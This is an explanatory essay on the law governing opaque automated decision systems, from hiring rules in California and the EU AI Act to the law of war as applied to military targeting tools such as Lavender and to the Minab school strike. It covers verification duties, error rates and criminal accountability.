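California's privacy rules apply only to tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. An employer can avoid them if someone who understands the output reviews it, considers other information and has the authority to change the result. Applicants can ask an employer not to use such a tool on them, with some exceptions, including one for employers that let them appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. The rules also protect trade secrets. Separate California civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. These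 records may be more useful in a disparate impact case than a right to an explanation, because they are the kind of evidence that Mobley's lawyers have struggled to collect.

Colorado's right to correct data only helps applicants whose rejection rested on a factual mistake. An applicant who scored low on accurate data would have to rely on the human review. The experiments on automation bias give some reason to expect that a reviewer who sees the original score first will often confirm it.

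### The EU AI Act and its military exclusion

The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers must test and document this software and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must tell applicants that they are using it and keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

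Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the employer when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so an employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter approve every rejection. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, applicants probably won't have it until the Act's other duties for those systems begin.

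The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer might meet this standard by saying that the recruiter did not open the file because of a low match score, which mostly reflected missing skills. The Act does not expressly require the employer to prove that this account is faithful, and it gives the applicant no right to a new decision. An applicant who doubts the answer can complain to a regulator, which can examine the technical documentation and demand records. If the applicant complains after seven months, however, the employer may have lawfully deleted the logs.

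None of this applies to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. The Act's preamble explains that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force, the Act can still apply to the police version. But a person whom a targeting model wrongly marks as a militant has no right under the Act to notice or an explanation, so any duty to justify an attack on that person must come from the law of war or the attacking state's own rules.

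## The law of war when a target recommendation cannot be explained

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places duties on those who plan and approve attacks, but it gives people no right to know why an armed force attacked them. The main source of these duties is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined it, but many of its targeting rules also bind them as customary law, which consists of practices that states accept as legally required. None of these rules mentions software, so lawyers disagree about whether an officer can obey them while relying on a recommendation that nobody can explain.

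### What commanders have to know

Distinction is the duty to attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* stresses the timing because a building's use can change. A civilian can also become a lawful target by taking a direct part in the fighting, but a US Navy handbook says international law does not define direct participation. Officers must judge honestly from the facts available. If they doubt whether someone is a civilian, the treaty requires them to presume civilian status.

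Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. To judge this, a commander needs to know who is near the target and how much the target matters. The law sets no fixed number of civilian deaths that a given military advantage can justify. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) quotes Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, who said that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on some occasions but definitely not on others.

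Precautions in attack are the steps planners must take to protect civilians. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and take "constant care" throughout the operation. According to Lawfare, US forces have often studied daily activity around a site before an attack and drawn up lists of places not to strike.

### Whether verification requires an explanation

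In his 2024 Lieber Institute article, Scott Sullivan argues that opaque models make all three duties hard to meet. Officers can't judge honestly from facts they don't know. Software may estimate civilian harm well, but military advantage depends on a strategy that changes during a war, and Germany has said that this advantage can't be calculated in the abstract. If a model combines harm and advantage into one recommendation, the commander can't see how it weighed them, and a later reviewer would have nearly as much trouble. Sullivan adds that a target is difficult to verify without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it.

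Verifying a target recommendation requires access to the evidence behind it, but does not always require an account of how the model weighed that evidence. Suppose a system recommends bombing a warehouse because trucks arrive there at night and someone mentioned it in an intercepted call. An officer who receives the images and the transcript can check both, even if nobody knows how much each contributed, whereas a score alone gives the officer nothing to check. The weighing matters more when each fact is innocent by itself, as a change of phone usually is.

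Sullivan's point about proportionality applies only to software that weighs civilian harm against military advantage. Scharf and Bazzy note that neither Lavender nor the Gospel estimates civilian harm. They also describe a strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander whom Israel located with an experimental audio tool. Officers approved the strike despite warnings inside the military that it would require destroying several apartment buildings. It killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. An explanation of how the tool located him could not have shown the officers whether his death justified that harm.

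A score like Lavender's rates how likely a man is to belong to an armed group, not how important he is. An officer who knows only the score can't estimate the military advantage of killing him.

### Checks at every stage

Wolf looks for precautions that don't depend on the person who approves the target. He divides the use of a targeting system into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies at each, because carelessness at one stage can undo careful work at an earlier one. For example, planners might establish that a factory is a lawful target, then order pilots to bomb from so high that they can't tell it from a similar civilian factory. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the attackers mistook it for another building.

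The table applies Wolf's stages to Lavender as *+972 Magazine* described it and gives an example of a check at each stage. Wolf uses the magazine's account as an illustration and does not assume it is accurate.

| Stage | Lavender, as reported | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification: which groups are lawful targets | People, not software, decided that operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were | Compare the legal definition of "operative" with the training examples |
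| Choice of method: people, software or both | Software rated most residents and a person reviewed the results | Compare its error rate with that of ordinary analysis |
| Choice of features and threshold | The model combined many weak signs into a score from 1 to 100 | Measure how many flagged people are civilians, and raise the threshold |
| Classification of each person | An officer checked that the person was male | Look for evidence that the model did not use |
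| Identification and location | A second program, "Where's Daddy?", signaled when the person reached home | Confirm who is there before attacking |

Wolf thinks using AI leaves the legal qualification stage unchanged, since lawyers decide which groups an army may attack. But the training examples can change that decision in practice. One source said Lavender's training examples included civilian employees of a Hamas-run ministry. A model trained on such examples will flag people from a wider group than the lawyers approved. Another source, quoted by Scharf and Bazzy, said the number of targets depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is."

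A looser threshold misses fewer militants but exposes more civilians to attack. In Wolf's example, 99% of the people who show every suspicious feature are militants, but only half of all militants show every feature. Suppose there are 10,000 militants. The strict rule finds 5,000 of them and wrongly lists about 50 civilians. If a looser rule finds 8,000 militants but 10% of the names on its list are wrong, the list includes almost 900 civilians. The army could truthfully call the list 90% accurate, even though more than one in five of the names added by loosening the rule are civilians.

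The law requires only feasible precautions. Wolf interprets this as weighing the civilians a measure would save against its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. For 1,000 flagged people, halving an error rate of 20% would remove 100 civilians from the list, while halving a rate of 1% would remove five. Accepting the same delay might therefore be legally required in the first case but not the second. An army that has never measured its error rate cannot make this comparison, so Wolf treats measuring it as a precaution in its own right.

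A reviewer adds protection only by catching errors that the software missed. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman whom Lavender flagged by mistake, but not a civilian man. Wolf thinks it is more useful to give reviewers some of the underlying data and enough time to ask whether the result makes sense. He says their success would also depend on how understandable the system is, so explanations still have a place in his approach.

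A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform classifies and locates him at the same moment, but a system like Lavender classifies and locates people in separate steps, so identification needs its own check. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time. Attacking people at home raises a separate problem under the duty to reduce civilian harm, because it endangers their families and neighbors even if the identification is correct.

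Wolf shows that an army can do a lot to verify targets without being able to explain its model. After the strike on the school in Minab, Völkerrechtsblog argued that the duty to verify must include ensuring that the AI system itself is accurate and reliable. But an officer has to decide about one person, and error rates only describe a whole list. Wolf does not say what probability is high enough. He says only that an extremely high error rate, if reviewers do not correct it, may make the attacks indiscriminate, meaning that they do not properly distinguish military targets from civilians.

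### When a mistake becomes a crime

Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that an attack can break the law of war without being a war crime. The state may be responsible for the breach, but a court can convict an individual only if that person had a guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, this usually means intent or knowledge, so carelessness is normally not enough.

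An analyst who approves a civilian as a target on a model's advice usually means to hit a militant. Scharf and Bazzy therefore think the question is whether relying on the model was a reasonable mistake. An opaque model makes guilty knowledge harder to prove because the analyst may have had no way to see the error. A believable explanation that misrepresents how the model reached its recommendation could make it harder still, by giving the analyst an honest reason to believe the target was lawful.

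A commander who knows the error rate can foresee that some strikes will hit civilians, but not which ones. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that this statistical knowledge is enough.

Prosecutors also have to show what caused the attack. Scharf and Bazzy warn that several programs and people may have contributed, and that a model may have changed by the time investigators examine it. An army could reduce the second problem by saving each version of the model and the data it used for each target.

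Some scholars propose strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy reject this because guilt is central to such serious crimes. Strict liability would also require a new treaty and changes to the Rome Statute, and they fear that reopening existing treaties could weaken them. They suggest that courts instead adapt two existing doctrines.

One possible basis for accountability is command responsibility, under which military leaders can be guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Scharf and Bazzy would treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate." A commander would have to make sure it was properly tested, monitor it and stop it when necessary. Since punishing software is pointless, discipline would fall on the people behind it. Scharf and Bazzy would also extend the role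 of commander to operators, procurement officers and developers, who may influence the choice of targets more than an officer in the field does.

The other doctrine is accessory liability, which covers people who knowingly contribute to someone else's crime. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had knowingly supplied weapons and support to the group that carried out the killings. Scharf and Bazzy argue that an operator, commander or developer who knowingly helps to deploy a dangerous system could also be an accessory, with the software as a "digital co-perpetrator."

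Both proposals are weak because they depend on a crime by someone else, whether the commander's subordinate or the person the accessory helped. Software cannot form an intent, as Scharf and Bazzy accept, so if every person involved honestly meant to attack militants, there may be no crime for a commander or accessory to answer for. Katanga's case does not solve this problem, because the militia he helped meant to attack civilians. Command responsibility also requires effective control, and a contractor's engineer who chose the training data usually has no power to stop a strike.

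Scharf and Bazzy say accessory liability would remove the incentive to remain ignorant of how a system works. That is doubtful if guilt depends on knowledge, since a developer who never measured the error rate would be harder to convict. Their proposal to also cover people who "should have known" partly solves this problem, but it goes beyond Katanga's case, in which the court found actual knowledge. Their proposals apply most clearly to people who knew a system was failing and kept using it.

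### The legal case over Minab

The strike on Minab's school shows how these rules apply when the reported error is easy to understand. Following early reports, the March 2026 Just Security analysis assumes that officers used an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency label without checking it against current images. Under the stricter reading of distinction, the attack was unlawful simply because the building was a school. Under the US view, a reasonable, good-faith belief satisfies the duty, so the attack's legality depends on how well the officers checked the target.

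The case that the attackers failed to take adequate precautions is stronger. The school stood at a fixed location, and its conversion to civilian use was visible in commercial satellite images. Under Wolf's test, the potential benefit of checking was enormous, and it required only looking at a recent image. The strike also came on the first day of a war that the attackers started, so time pressure is a weaker excuse than it would be for a target that appeared suddenly. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the strike a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake."

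Just Security raises another possible breach. Three missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. If officers could have seen the result of the first strike and stopped the other missiles, they may have violated the duty of constant care. If the missiles' course was already fixed, an investigator would have to ask why the plan left no chance to reassess after the first strike.

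According to the same analysis, a war crime would be much harder to prove, because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school, and command responsibility probably would not apply unless someone had warned commanders about the wrong label. The analysis describes the required fault as consciously disregarding clear information, but the Rome Statute uses that standard for civilian superiors. For military commanders, as Scharf and Bazzy say, the standard is "should have known." This lower standard would not help a prosecutor much, since a subordinate must still have committed a crime.

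Later reporting complicates the claim that nobody knew. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarizes a CNN report in which three sources described repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. If senior officials ignored those warnings, it is easier to argue that they consciously accepted a risk. But a general warning that many records were old is weaker evidence of this than a warning about this building would be.

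Other lawyers think a war crime is easier to establish. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. It argues that the failure at Minab was so obvious that the attackers would struggle to deny having at least accepted the risk. This inference seems too quick, because large organizations can overlook obvious facts, and an officer who trusted an official database may never have thought about the risk.

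According to the World Socialist Web Site's *UN report finds "reasonable grounds" for US war crimes in missile strike* (2026), the UN fact-finding mission based its war-crime finding on a different charge, launching an indiscriminate attack. This charge may not require proof that the attackers knew they were hitting a school, but a criminal court would still require proof of their state of mind. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thought the mission could have made a more convincing case.

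According to Just Security, individual accountability is more likely under US military law, which punishes dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty to check the target, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. The prosecutor would not have to prove intent to hit a school. But the offense applies only to uniformed personnel, so civilian analysts and a contractor's engineers could not be charged with it.

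The way software presents a record could affect such a case. Approving the target would be hard to excuse if the officer's screen showed that nobody had checked the label for ten years, but the officer could more plausibly blame the system if the screen showed only a recommendation. Just Security suggests that the software may have "laundered" the old label by making it look like the result of fresh analysis.

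*The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, November 2026) examines the available evidence on whether the strike broke the law of war. *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues that this law is not suited to giving the public the quick legal answers it wants after civilians die. One reason is that legality depends heavily on what the attackers knew, and most of that evidence is in their own files.

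### Secrecy and outside review

Secrecy can keep outsiders from examining the software, the evidence for a target and the inquiry after a strike. Disclosing a model's features could help militants avoid detection, which may justify keeping the features secret. That risk is a weaker reason for withholding the date of the last check on a building that the attacker has already destroyed.

Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare before using them. Scharf and Bazzy say systems such as Lavender need such a review, but they acknowledge that the treaty does not bind Israel. States do not have to publish these reviews, and a review before deployment may not cover later changes to the model or its threshold.

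States must investigate credible allegations of war crimes by their own forces. Another Just Security article notes that the administrative investigation a military may open first is not a criminal one, but that its investigators should refer any sign of a crime to the military's criminal investigators. A retired service member told the article's researchers that the command environment shapes what a commander considers "worthy of inquiry." An officer under pressure to produce targets quickly may therefore also be under pressure not to ask why a target was wrong.

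According to Common Dreams, UN experts complained that neither the US nor Israel had published any findings on Minab, and 25 Democratic senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for the Pentagon's results and a plan to prevent a repetition. The senators had to ask the department under investigation for its own findings, but a legislature or a judge could examine classified evidence without releasing it. European courts already do something similar with trade secrets when a company refuses to explain an automated decision.

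### What governments have agreed to

Sullivan describes a decline in official attention to explainability. NATO's first AI strategy named "Explainability and Traceability" as a core principle and called for systems that people could appropriately understand. The revised strategy reaffirmed the principles but set no goals for making newer, more complex models explainable. Sullivan suspects that ChatGPT's success encouraged militaries to develop powerful systems first and address explainability later.

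In November 2023, the US and a number of other governments adopted a political declaration on using AI and autonomy responsibly in their armed forces. It commits them to data sources, design procedures and documentation that are "transparent and auditable," but does not mention explainability. Sullivan objects that this commitment covers what goes into a model but not the model itself, though auditable data might have exposed the old label at Minab. A more serious weakness is that the declaration is not legally binding.

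Wolf cites the Red Cross's April 2025 submission on military AI to the UN Secretary-General among the works that stress the duty to verify targets, and again on the danger of bias. This approach relies on existing law, which applies to decision-support systems whether or not states agree on new rules.

UN negotiations have concentrated on weapons that select and attack targets without human approval. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, but they decide by consensus and disagree about whether new rules should be binding. Scharf and Bazzy criticize UN expert groups for focusing narrowly on fully autonomous weapons. New rules with the same focus would not cover systems like Lavender and Maven, in which a person formally approves each target, even if the approval takes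 only 20 seconds.
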